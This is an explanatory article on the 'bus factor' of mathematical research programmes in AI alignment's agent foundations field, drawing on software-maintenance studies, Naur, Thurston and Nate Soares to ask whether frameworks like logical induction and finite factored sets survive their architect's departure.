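# Bus factor in alignment theory: what happens to a mathematical research programme when its architect moves on

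## Agent foundations and the people who built its frameworks

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that seeks a mathematical account of how agents reason and act, as groundwork for aligning advanced AI. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. An agent, in this literature, is anything that forms a picture of the world and picks actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Most alignment researchers study existing systems by training language models, testing them and examining their internal workings. Researchers in agent foundations work mainly with definitions and proofs. They ask, for example, what it means for a physical system to choose, or how a reasoner could trust a successor more capable than itself.

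Agent foundations is a small field, and a few people designed most of its mathematics. One of them, Scott Garrabrant, led the work on logical induction, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, three of its best-known theories. A theory that depends heavily on one person may stall when that person changes interests, changes jobs or runs out of money, and it is not obvious that anyone else can continue it.

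### Where the field came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave agent foundations its name and for about a decade employed many of the people who worked on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to believe that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

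Mathematical research became MIRI's main work in 2013. The following year Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote a research agenda, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six problem areas under it. These include corrigibility (how to build an AI system that lets people correct it) and reasoning under logical uncertainty (how to form sensible beliefs about mathematical facts that nobody has yet worked out). In 2016 MIRI retitled the agenda "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" to distinguish it from a new agenda on machine learning. MIRI planned to give each agenda about half of the researchers' time, according to *New paper* (2016), the post that announced the newer one.

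MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* argues for working on theory before the machines it concerns exist. Since little was known about how such systems would work, it argues, researchers could best prepare by developing the basic concepts that later engineers would need. This puts the field between disciplines. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* describes studying a real phenomenon almost exclusively by mathematical means, while still being unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones to study.

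MIRI's commitment to agent foundations varied. From 2017 to 2020 its leaders put their main effort into a different, engineering-heavy line of research, and in 2023 they made policy and public communication the priority. Garrabrant therefore produced both Cartesian frames and finite factored sets while MIRI's leaders placed their main hopes in other work.

### Embedded agency

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it cannot model that world from outside. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent is separate from its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about his own mind because it is not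 part of the game.

Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her mind is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete, detailed model of it. Her own decision is also part of that world. Because she is made of the same kind of material as everything else, she can alter herself, for better or worse, and parts of her can work against the rest.

Mapping a road can illustrate one of the difficulties. Suppose someone must map the final route of a road that is still being built, and the builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. However careful the mapmaker is, the map can't be accurate, because whatever it shows changes where the road goes. Someone surveying a finished road from a hilltop doesn't have this problem.

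Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problems: how an embedded agent can compare actions when it will only ever take one of them, how it can model a world bigger than itself, how it can build a more capable successor that will still respect its goals, and how it can keep its own components from working against each other. They warn that the four are closely entangled.

The link to AI safety is looser than the word "foundations" suggests. Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems while thinking about agency in the wrong terms, and they doubt that ordinary work on AI capabilities will correct this. They do not expect a future system to cause harm because it is bad at a particular puzzle about choice. They liken the research to science rather than engineering because it starts from whatever is confusing, while most alignment work starts from what a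 system has to do. They say that their survey does not argue the case at length and treats embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle.

### The frameworks in order

A plain question lies behind each of the main works.

- In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, in *Reflective Oracles*, asked whether a reasoner can treat other reasoners as ordinary parts of its world, like rocks or clouds, even when they are all trying to predict one another.
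- In 2016, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, in *Logical Induction*, asked how sure one should be of a mathematical claim before anyone has had time to prove or refute it.
- In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* as a series of online posts, asking what a theory of agents would look like if it applied to Emmy as well as to Alexei.
- In October 2020, Garrabrant asked in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* how one and the same world can divide into "agent" and "environment" in many different ways, and how those divisions relate.
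- In 2021, Garrabrant, in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, asked whether one can work out what comes before what from data alone, without a ready-made list of variables.
- At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team, Garrabrant included, left MIRI to continue as independent researchers, as MIRI had announced in its newsletter.

Unlike the other works on the list, *Embedded Agency* is a survey of open problems and has no central theorem of its own. An AI Alignment Forum topic page with the same title describes the subject as "not a fully formalized research agenda". But the survey explains how the other works fit together. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, which records a paper version in early 2019 and a substantial revision in August 2020, lists reflective oracles and logical induction as reading on modelling a world from within. Both are older than the survey, so researchers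 had partial answers before they had a common name for the problem. Garrabrant later opened his first post on Cartesian frames with faults in older models of agency, citing *Embedded Agency* for one of them, and closed the finite factored sets paper by discussing how the theory might apply to embedded agents.

### The people

Garrabrant earned a doctorate in mathematics at UCLA, specialising in combinatorics, before he joined MIRI. He told Daniel Filan (2021) in *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, that he had spent the past year thinking largely by himself and that the isolation had been good for his work. He said he had previously made the mistake of averaging his views with those of the people around him.

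Abram Demski worked with Garrabrant at MIRI and co-wrote *Embedded Agency* with him. Garrabrant also thanks Sam Eisenstat, another mathematician at the institute, among others, for discussing finite factored sets with him. Soares, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, led MIRI for much of this period. He and Yudkowsky set up the agent foundations team and, in the newsletter's word, "sponsored" it, so their opinion of the work carried considerable weight.

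Three other researchers have each directed their own programme and can be compared with Garrabrant. Vanessa Kosoy wrote the learning-theoretic agenda, a search for mathematical guarantees about agents that learn. John Wentworth, who works independently, is best known for natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds looking at the same world would tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. Paul Christiano helped write the reflective oracles paper while at UC Berkeley. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

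### Frameworks and research programmes

A framework is a set of definitions and theorems that people can state and check without its author. A research programme consists of a framework, its purpose, its open problems and the judgement about what to try next. The architect sets the programme's direction and decides which definitions to keep or replace.

Outsiders can adopt a framework in their own way. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) restates logical induction under the name "Garrabrant induction", and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on reflective oracles a decade after they first appeared. Researchers can also adapt a framework for a new audience. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild rewrote part of the theory of Cartesian frames for philosophers, using a corporation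 with sales and finance departments as the example of an agent that contains smaller agents. A philosopher can follow the argument without sharing Garrabrant's concerns about AI.

The rest of a programme is harder to hand over, though some of it can be written down. Garrabrant ends the finite factored sets paper with several pages of open problems and speculation, and warns that some of these directions will very likely be dead ends. He gives three candidate definitions for extending the theory to infinite sets and says which one he favours. In the introduction to the online version, *Finite Factored Sets*, he promises further writing on embedded agency.

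A newcomer who started from that list could still go astray. Garrabrant told Filan in June 2021 that his own plans for finite factored sets differed quite a bit from the use he had presented. He did not intend to work much with probability, although the paper's central theorem is about it. Someone relying only on the paper might well have kept working on probability when Garrabrant was already moving away from it.

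Logical induction is an even clearer case, because two people who both knew the theorems well disagreed about what they were good for and what to do next, so the framework led to two programmes. By Garrabrant's account, Demski took logical induction more seriously than anyone and was doing a good deal of work that grew out of it. Garrabrant had come to feel that it rested on a notion of time he did not understand, and he wanted to go back and rebuild from there.

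This gap would probably matter less in an established branch of mathematics, where many people share a sense of which problems deserve attention, and someone who proves a good theorem can expect others to see the next step. Agent foundations has far less of that shared judgement, since its researchers are still arguing over which objects to study. Choosing the definitions is a large part of the work, and in a programme with one architect, that person does most of the choosing.

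An architect's departure can therefore end a research programme even though every theorem still holds. How often this happens is an empirical question. Answering it requires finding out whether other people extend the framework, borrow its results, replace it or leave it alone after the architect goes, and whether anyone revives a framework that has gone years without a new result. Another question is how to preserve a framework well enough that a stranger could resume the research as well as check the proofs.

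## What bus factor means for a mathematical theory

Bus factor is the smallest number of people whose loss would stop a project. The term comes from software engineering, where many people say "truck factor" instead. Both names come from asking whether the other developers could manage if a vehicle hit the key ones.

People worried about projects that depended on one person before the term "bus factor" existed. In 1994 someone on the mailing list for Python, then a young programming language, posted a made-up notice of the death of its creator, Guido van Rossum. The writer had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum. Python later gained a large community of developers and stopped depending on him.

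### Estimating bus factor from code

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) tells the Python story and then gives a five-step algorithm that estimates bus factor from a project's recorded history.

1. List the project's source files, leaving out documentation and any code that came from elsewhere.
2. Merge duplicate identities. Two accounts count as one person if they share an email address or if their names differ by at most one character.
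3. Trace who created each file and who changed it afterwards.
4. Score each developer's authorship of each file, and decide who counts as an author of it.
5. Remove developers one at a time, starting with whoever is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number removed is the bus factor.

The score in step 4 is

$$3.293 + 1.098 \times FA + 0.164 \times DL - 0.321 \times \ln(1 + AC)$$

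where FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes everyone else made. A developer counts as an author if the score is at least 3.293 and is also more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ann created a file and then changed it 10 times, Ben changed it 20 times and Cara changed it once. Ben scores 5.78, Ann 5.04 and Cara 2.35, so Ann and Ben are both authors and Cara is not.

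Suppose the project has ten files. Ann is the only author of four, Ben of three and Cara of one, and Ann and Ben share the other two. If Ann leaves, six files still have an author. If Ben leaves too, only Cara's file does, so the bus factor is two.

Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular GitHub projects. About a third had a bus factor of one, and nearly a third had a bus factor of two. Linux had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a bus factor of 250 when the algorithm included thousands of short installation recipes from contributors, and 2 when it didn't.

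They also asked the developers whether the estimates were right. Among the projects whose developers gave a clear answer, 84% agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified the main developers, but only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Many of the others expected someone else to take over. One developer said that even the original author has to relearn code that is old enough. Another said that the real danger was losing institutional memory, which no automatic method could measure unless all of a project's communication was public.

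### Projects that lost their main developers

Some of these projects find someone to take over. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) started with the 500 most popular GitHub projects in each of six programming languages and filtered these down to 1,932. They used the same algorithm to identify each project's core developers, and counted a developer as gone if their last contribution came at least a year before the project's most recent one. A project suffered a loss when all its core developers were gone, and survived if at least one new core developer emerged after its latest loss.

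By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their core developers, and 128 of those (41%) survived. In 86% of the recoveries, a single new developer revived the project, and most of the rescuers arrived within a year.

Thirty-three of the rescuers answered a survey. The most common motive was that they were using the software themselves (53%). Only 16% said they wanted to keep the project from dying. Friendly and active owners or members helped most often, and lack of time was the most common barrier. Some rescuers also struggled to get permission to change the project's main copy, because the people who could grant it had disappeared.

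Results from popular projects are probably too optimistic. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller. Nearly 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. The two studies differ on whether younger or older projects are more likely to survive, but in both, recovery usually depended on one person.

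If the people who rescue abandoned projects are mostly their users, a theory in agent foundations starts at a disadvantage. A company that relies on abandoned software has to fix or replace it, but few people's work stops because a theory of agency is missing a theorem.

### Four jobs

Code that nobody maintains eventually stops running because the machines and other programs around it keep changing, but a proof doesn't wear out this way. A theory can therefore fail only in what people are able to do with it, which includes at least four things: checking its results, teaching them, extending them, and changing its definitions when those prove wrong.

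Checking a theory means confirming that its theorems follow from its definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of about 15,000 pages. In 2015 Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes* reported that perhaps only four living people, all in their sixties or seventies, understood it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so checking the theorem no longer depends on those few experts. AI agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote the Lean version in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in one published argument and used a different route.

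Mathematicians call this kind of rewriting formalisation, and it does much less for teaching. Nobody will learn group theory by reading 43 million lines of code. Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematical knowledge is held mainly in the minds of a community, and that written documents play a supporting role.

A theorem can stay in use long after most people have lost the ability to teach it. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says when a four-dimensional shape is equivalent to a sphere. Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021) describes how he persuaded the leading experts in person but published little more than an outline. Readers could follow it only with help from Freedman or someone who had learned the proof from him. Freedman moved on to other work. Other mathematicians assumed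 his theorem was true and used it to prove many more, but eventually, in his words, "no one under 40 years old knew the proof." Peter Teichner, who had learned it from Freedman, arranged for him to lecture on it again in 2013. The resulting book, published in 2021, is almost 500 pages long and corrects a handful of errors.

Extending a theory means proving new things about the objects it defines. This takes more skill than checking, but if the question is already clear, it doesn't have to be done by the architect, or even by a person. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture, open since 1946, about distances between points in the plane. Everyone already agreed on what the conjecture meant. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, note that five mathematicians posted a simplified and checked version of the argument on the same day.

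Changing the definitions is different because nobody can tell from the theory alone that they are wrong. Garrabrant's doubts about the notion of time in logical induction concerned whether the mathematics described what he wanted to understand, so they did not require any of the theorems to be false.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no proof checker can make this judgement. Testing mechanically whether a formal definition matches an informal idea would require a formal version of the idea, and someone would then have to decide whether that version was faithful. They looked at ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 with computer-checked proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a person had to read took up only 55.6 kilobytes. But those statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, each of which an expert would have to compare with the usual meaning.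 They conclude that a human must make the final decision. Their argument rules out a proof checker, but it doesn't show that an AI system could never make this kind of judgement. The judgement is even harder in agent foundations, because many of the ideas have no usual meaning to compare a definition with.

### A bus factor for each job

A theory's bus factor depends on the job, because different people can do different jobs. A programme might, for example, have four members and need only one capable person to keep each job going.

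| | Checking | Teaching | Extending | Changing definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Omar | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ruth | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tom | yes | no | no | no |
| **Bus factor** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

Very little changes if Tom leaves. If Ines leaves, the other three can still check the proofs, Omar and Ruth can still teach them, and Omar can keep proving theorems, so the programme could look healthy for years. But if one of its central definitions turns out to be a mistake, nobody left can replace it, and Omar's new theorems will be about the wrong concept.

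In real programmes, a good teacher may never have checked every proof, and someone may prove new theorems while taking an old one on trust, as the users of Freedman's theorem did.

### Why counting authors gives too high a number

Counting the names on a theory's papers is the easiest way to estimate its bus factor, but it usually gives too high a number for the harder jobs. More than 100 people wrote parts of the classification proof, each of which required only some of the knowledge needed to understand the whole. *Mathematics and Mathematics Education in the 21st Century* suggests that by 2022, very likely only one person who understood the whole proof had not retired.

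A list of authors also doesn't record what each person did. One may have supplied the definitions, another a single lemma and a third most of the explanation. Garrabrant wrote the philosophers' version of Cartesian frames with two co-authors. Their names on the paper are good evidence that they could explain the theory, but much weaker evidence that either could redesign it. An author who hasn't worked on a subject for ten years may also have to learn it again.

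Counting contributors by name can be misleading even in software, where the records are far more detailed than in mathematics. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and defines bus factor as the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's contributions. The share of projects that appeared to depend on one developer rose from 90.15% to 96.48% after the researchers merged duplicate identities.

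Co-authors may also leave together. *Bus factor, boss factor, and the economics of disappearing maintainers* (Villa, 2019) points out that accidents are rare and that people mostly leave open-source projects because their employment changes. If a whole team works for one company, a single decision by that company can remove all of them. Villa therefore suggests counting employers as well as people.

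The count can understate how many people are able to check the theory, since any competent reader who has worked through the proofs can do so without being an author. But an overestimate is more dangerous. Engineers interviewed for *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) warned that it can create a false sense of security. Many engineers surveyed for the same study wanted a tool to list the key people along with the number. Names would be useful for a theory too, since in the example above it matters a great deal whether Ines or Tom leaves.

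### Five possible fates

After an architect moves on, several things can happen to the framework.

- It is **continued** if other people extend it without a long break, with or without the architect's help.
- It is **absorbed** if other work uses its results while nobody develops the original programme.
- It is **superseded** if the architect or someone else replaces it with a framework meant to do the same job better.
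- It is **dormant** if no new results on it have appeared for at least three years.
- It is **revived** if it was dormant and has since gained new results, as distinct from new citations.

A new result here is a theorem, counterexample or definition that adds to the framework itself. A clearer explanation of an old proof, though valuable, doesn't count. A "long break" means three years, so that a framework can't be both continued and dormant. Other labels can overlap. A superseded framework will often be dormant too, and this may be a sign of progress. *MALTA* (2026) cites a survey of developers who had formally closed their software projects. The two most common reasons were that an alternative had overtaken the project and that the project had evolved into a successor.

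The three-year limit is a convention, and a different limit would change the labels. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Beyond the Grave*, examined 18,030 scientific software projects and found that all of them counted as abandoned with a limit of one month without activity, and 8,010 did with a limit of 36 months. A short limit would work especially badly for mathematics, where a single proof can take years. Even three years may be too short for a difficult theory with few researchers.

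Dormancy also doesn't show why the work stopped. Malviya Thakur and colleagues studied 750 projects that had gone quiet and then shown new activity. They could not identify why most of them had gone quiet. Among the rest, about half had stopped after reaching a stable release or some other milestone, and about 30% because the maintainer had left or burned out. In 11.5% of the apparent revivals, the new activity consisted only of automatic updates or of at most five changes before the project went quiet again.

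Citations can create the same illusion for a theory. A framework whose last new theorem appeared in 2020 is dormant by the end of 2023, even if ten papers have cited it every year since. If those papers mention it only as background, no other label applies. If one of them uses its main theorem as a step in a proof about something else, the framework is also absorbed. It is revived only when someone adds to the framework itself, for example by proving the main theorem under weaker assumptions, and one such paper counts for more than all the earlier citations.

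## Why few researchers take up another person's programme

A research programme continues after its architect moves on only if someone else wants to take it up and understands it well enough to do so. Nate Soares argues that people capable of leading such work nearly always pursue their own direction instead. The computer scientist Peter Naur and the mathematician William Thurston argue that much of what a successor needs to know exists only in the heads of the people who did the work.

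### Soares's argument

In 2023 Soares explained why he expected alignment to take a long time however many people worked on it. Researchers "stack", in his term, if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He thought alignment researchers mostly don't. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not help each other, Wentworth's arrival sped up neither, Adam Shimi's sped up none of the three, and Kosoy's work did not overlap with that of the other four.

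His explanation runs as follows.

1. The range of possible approaches to alignment is extremely broad.
2. Most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them.
3. Few people have an intuition that leads towards a plausible solution, and those few are spread thinly over the whole range.
4. Each new person with such an intuition is therefore likely to start in a new direction.

Soares's argument is about leaders, and he accepts that support staff and like-minded colleagues can help, guessing that they might double a leader's speed. His example of such colleagues is Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor. Together they extended Kosoy's programme by developing infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described to Filan (2021) as a way of dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning theory. Non-realizability means that the real world may not match any hypothesis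 a learner can consider. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor traces the collaboration to Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models and says that the two had worked on it for five months. In a later note, Diffractor sends beginners to an introduction by a third person, Brittany Gelb, because the original posts use obsolete notation.

Soares thinks that pursuing separate directions is a healthy way for a field to grow. Newton and Einstein also pursued their own directions, and later generations followed whoever had found something good enough. Still, he had tried several ways to get capable leaders to work in the same direction. He had failed, but accepted that someone else might succeed.

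### The 30-year model

Soares illustrates the consequence with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of work on it. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader started, and nobody who joins later can make it arrive sooner.

Suppose three leaders start in years 0, 5 and 12 and, working separately, get their first solution in year 30. If they could instead divide a single 30-year approach perfectly among themselves, they would have done 5 years' worth of work by year 5 and 19 by year 12. The three of them would then finish the remaining 11 just before year 16, about 14 years sooner than by working separately.

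Separate programmes are slow, but in the model they limit the damage from a departure, because the field doesn't depend on any one architect. If the first leader quits in year 20 and nobody takes over, the second still finishes in year 35. Twenty years of work are wasted, but the solution comes only five years late.

Soares thinks this is true of only some alignment research. Elsewhere he imagines a problem that needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 split into five-year tasks that many people can do at once. The other 100 form four tasks of 25 years each, and hiring more people won't finish any of them sooner. He thinks it is fairly easy to divide up the work of observing how existing AI systems behave, but not the work of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. Agent foundations is mostly a search for concepts, so his argument applies to it more than to most alignment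 research.

### Does working separately slow the search?

Several people who replied to Soares objected to the fixed 30 years. Nobody knows in advance how long an approach will take, and some may be much quicker than others. One of them suggested a random time instead, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. If $n$ leaders start together and work independently, taking times $T_1, \dots, T_n$, the expected wait for the first success is

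$$E[\min(T_1, \dots, T_n)] = \frac{30}{n}$$

Five independent leaders would need six years on average, exactly as if they had divided one project perfectly.

But the exponential distribution makes the strong assumption that progress doesn't accumulate, so an approach that somebody has pursued for 20 years is no closer to success than one started this morning. Another reply noted that Soares's point still holds if every approach needs some minimum time. If the minimum is 20 years and the remaining time is random with a mean of 10 years, the expected wait is $20 + 10/n$ years. The table compares the three versions.

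| Number of leaders | Always 30 years | Random, no minimum | Random, 20-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 22 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

The disagreement is therefore about how much of the time is unavoidable, and nobody has good figures for that. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers how far people or machines can divide research, work on the parts in parallel and combine the results. He calls this an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied.

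Another objection is that most approaches probably lead nowhere, and the only way to find out is to try them. If each has a one-in-ten chance of working, ten researchers pursuing ten independent approaches have a 65% chance that at least one works, compared with 10% if they all pursue the same one. Later arrivals can also learn from earlier failures. Soares himself suggested that a workable approach might be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier approaches.

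These are good objections to the idea that working separately slows the field down. But they don't contradict Soares's observation that new leaders rarely join existing programmes, which is what matters for the survival of any particular programme. Ten people working on ten separate programmes may well find an answer sooner, but each programme can still have a bus factor of one.

### Other reasons for not joining

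Some commenters disputed Soares's reasons. One said that most people they talked to did have research intuitions, but that many felt they weren't allowed a direction of their own, or thought they had to fit into someone else's plan to get paid. If so, researchers lack confidence and money more than ideas, and providing both would lead more of them to start their own programmes and quite possibly fewer to take up someone else's.

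Another commenter saw a management problem. In any field, adding people to a project rarely speeds it up in proportion, and a badly run team can get slower as it grows. Being good at mathematics doesn't make someone good at running teams, so mathematicians should expect to fail several times or find someone who knows how. This is a fair criticism of Soares's evidence, since he gives no details of what he tried. Better management is less convincing as a solution. A manager can divide up work once somebody knows what the parts are, for example by giving each mathematician a different lemma to prove, but it is much harder to divide up the work of deciding whether the definitions are right.

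Incentives may matter too. According to another reply, the online forums where much alignment research appears reward people for inventing their own formalism, while academic journals make authors build on earlier work. If so, the pattern is partly a habit of one community and could change.

Trammell notes that many copies of one AI model can start with identical weights and the same context, so unlike human researchers they do not need years of education before working together. They also share the same biases, which he considers a severe limitation at present. He suggests that an Einstein and a Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. If Soares is right that differing intuitions keep researchers from working together, such copies should be good at continuing one another's work but poor at finding new directions.

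### Naur on dead programs

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

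His main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a particular machine. Group A had written a good one, and Group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B got the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from Group A, then sent Group A its proposals for adding the new features. In several major cases, Group A saw at once that the proposal made no use of what the existing structure could already do, and that its patches would destroy the structure's power and simplicity. Group A could immediately suggest something simpler. This happened even though Group B was highly motivated and the documents discussed those parts of the structure at length.

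Other programmers later took over the compiler without Group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but all sorts of additions had made it ineffective.

According to Naur, people who have the theory of a program can do three things that documents can't fully pass on. They can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world, say why it is the way it is, and work out how best to change the program when the demands on it change. The third ability depends on seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought that no set of rules could capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.

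A successor in agent foundations has to know what the architect wanted a definition to capture, why the architect preferred it to the alternatives, and what to change if it fails. A paper can give the definition in full and still leave out the versions the architect tried first.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Reviving the program means rebuilding its theory in a new team, which Naur called "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. He thought this case would rarely arise, because a new team would almost always include someone who knew a little of the original theory. Even then, he expected revival to be costly and to produce a theory that differed from the original and might not fit the code.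 He advised discarding the program and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and might cost less.

This advice suggests another reason for what Soares observed. Even without a rare intuition, a talented newcomer may start a new framework because it takes less effort than spending years on someone else's.

Naur's evidence is thin for so strong a claim. He relied on a few cases that he or people he knew had experienced, and he inferred that revival is impossible from his premise that nobody can put this kind of theory into words. Developers have rescued many abandoned open-source projects, although some had help from earlier members. Revival in Naur's sense is also harder than adding results to a dormant framework, because a stranger could prove new theorems in the framework while understanding it quite differently from its architect.

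### Thurston's two fields

Thurston found a similar gap between what mathematicians know and what they write. He observed that within a subfield, one person can often explain an important new proof to another in minutes. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and the paper is 15 or 20 pages long and takes hours or days to read. People in conversation can draw, gesture and notice what the other person hasn't understood. A group in regular contact can therefore preserve ideas for years even though its papers express them poorly. Newcomers tend to take what they read more literally, and the formal machinery gradually replaces the ideas behind it.

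Thurston had seen mathematicians abandon a subject, and thought he was partly to blame. As a graduate student he began working on foliations, ways of splitting a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that gives the exact condition for a space to have a foliation. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was cleaning the field out. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and fairly soon he moved on as well.

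When mathematicians left foliation theory, William Thurston thought that many interesting and approachable questions remained, so he looked for other causes. His papers had made the subject hard to enter because they relied on background and insights that many readers didn't share, and they contained cryptic hints that most mathematicians never worked out. He had also assumed that other people wanted answers from him, but they also wanted to understand things for themselves and get credit for proving theorems. He was leaving them little chance to do either.

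William Thurston conjectured that all three-dimensional spaces have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved it for one large class. Few topologists knew the geometry he was using. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour of preparation to follow them. The reverse was true of other parts.

Thurston therefore put most of his effort into explaining the background and his ways of thinking. He sent his course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. The notes were still difficult, and readers told him their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. He was also slow to publish proofs of theorems he already knew how to prove, which let other people find proofs and get the credit. By the time he wrote about this in the 1990s, quite a few mathematicians had a working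 understanding of the subject, and it was thriving.

The architect had become somewhat detached from the programme. He regretted this but thought some detachment was almost inevitable, because an architect who really wants to hand a direction over to others has to stop thinking about it so hard. By this account, an architect's departure can be part of a successful handover.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be very careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need. The warning is reasonable, since Thurston's comparison rests on two fields and his own memory of them. But they also suggested that his analysis might fit other sciences better than mathematics, which has much more effective ways of establishing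 what is reliable. Agent foundations has proofs but no comparable way to establish that a definition is the right one. In that respect it is closer to the other sciences, so Thurston's account may fit it rather well.

### Cases from agent foundations

If Soares is right, researchers will tend to work on something else even when they fully understand another person's programme. Naur's and Thurston's arguments imply that a researcher who is keen to continue the programme will get stuck without the architect's help.

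The history of logical induction supports Soares's view. Garrabrant and Demski developed it in different directions, even though they were colleagues and could ask each other anything. Garrabrant told Filan that people at MIRI, and many others in AI safety, usually picked up his new ideas quickly because they shared his background. Poor communication is therefore unlikely to explain why his work and Demski's diverged.

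He had also found isolation helpful. He said that feedback from other people is grounding but can make ideas flow less freely, though he might want to work with others again later. An architect who works alone may well get further with an unusual intuition, but fewer people will absorb it while the work is under way.

Garrabrant's plans for finite factored sets differed from the use he had published, which is evidence that he knew things he hadn't written down. He planned to use the theory in many places where he would otherwise have drawn a diagram of arrows showing what depends on what, and he hoped to carry over a lot of his work on Cartesian frames. He explained this in a few sentences as soon as Filan asked, so this part of his knowledge could be put into words, unlike the knowledge Naur thought most important.

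Other parts would be harder to write down. Garrabrant said that he often works with ideas that are obviously wrong, for as long as they keep producing good ones. If correcting a model stops it from being fruitful, he undoes the correction. A successor would need a feel for which wrong models are worth keeping, and couldn't get that from a list of open problems.

Garrabrant told Filan about several projects that he hoped someone else would take up and didn't expect to do himself. They included restating the theory in category theory, a more abstract mathematical language, extending it to infinite sets, with possible uses in physics, and running a computer search for examples in which the theory reveals the order of events. He had left category theory out of the original partly so that readers would need very little background. Thurston had made room for others in a similar way, and other researchers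 did extend finite factored sets, so neither explanation holds in every case.

Gretta Duleba has described learning another person's programme. She had a background in computer science and software engineering, and had managed MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, when she began working full time on alignment research with Wentworth at the start of 2026. Her whole job is to understand his work on natural abstractions, which he explains to her as a side task. A few hours of his explanations take her about a week to work through.

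If "a few hours" means three and a week means 40 hours, each hour with Wentworth leads to about 13 hours of study. Some of that study probably covers general background she would have needed for any programme of this kind, so the figure overstates how much is specific to his.

Wentworth also publishes a good deal about where his programme stands. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) lists the main results so far. One of them, the Telephone Theorem, is that information which travels a long way through a physical system must be approximately conserved, as the energy of a gas is. The update also lists open problems, such as how to derive the laws of a system's large-scale behaviour from its small parts. Wentworth writes that he doesn't yet know what the next big step will look like.

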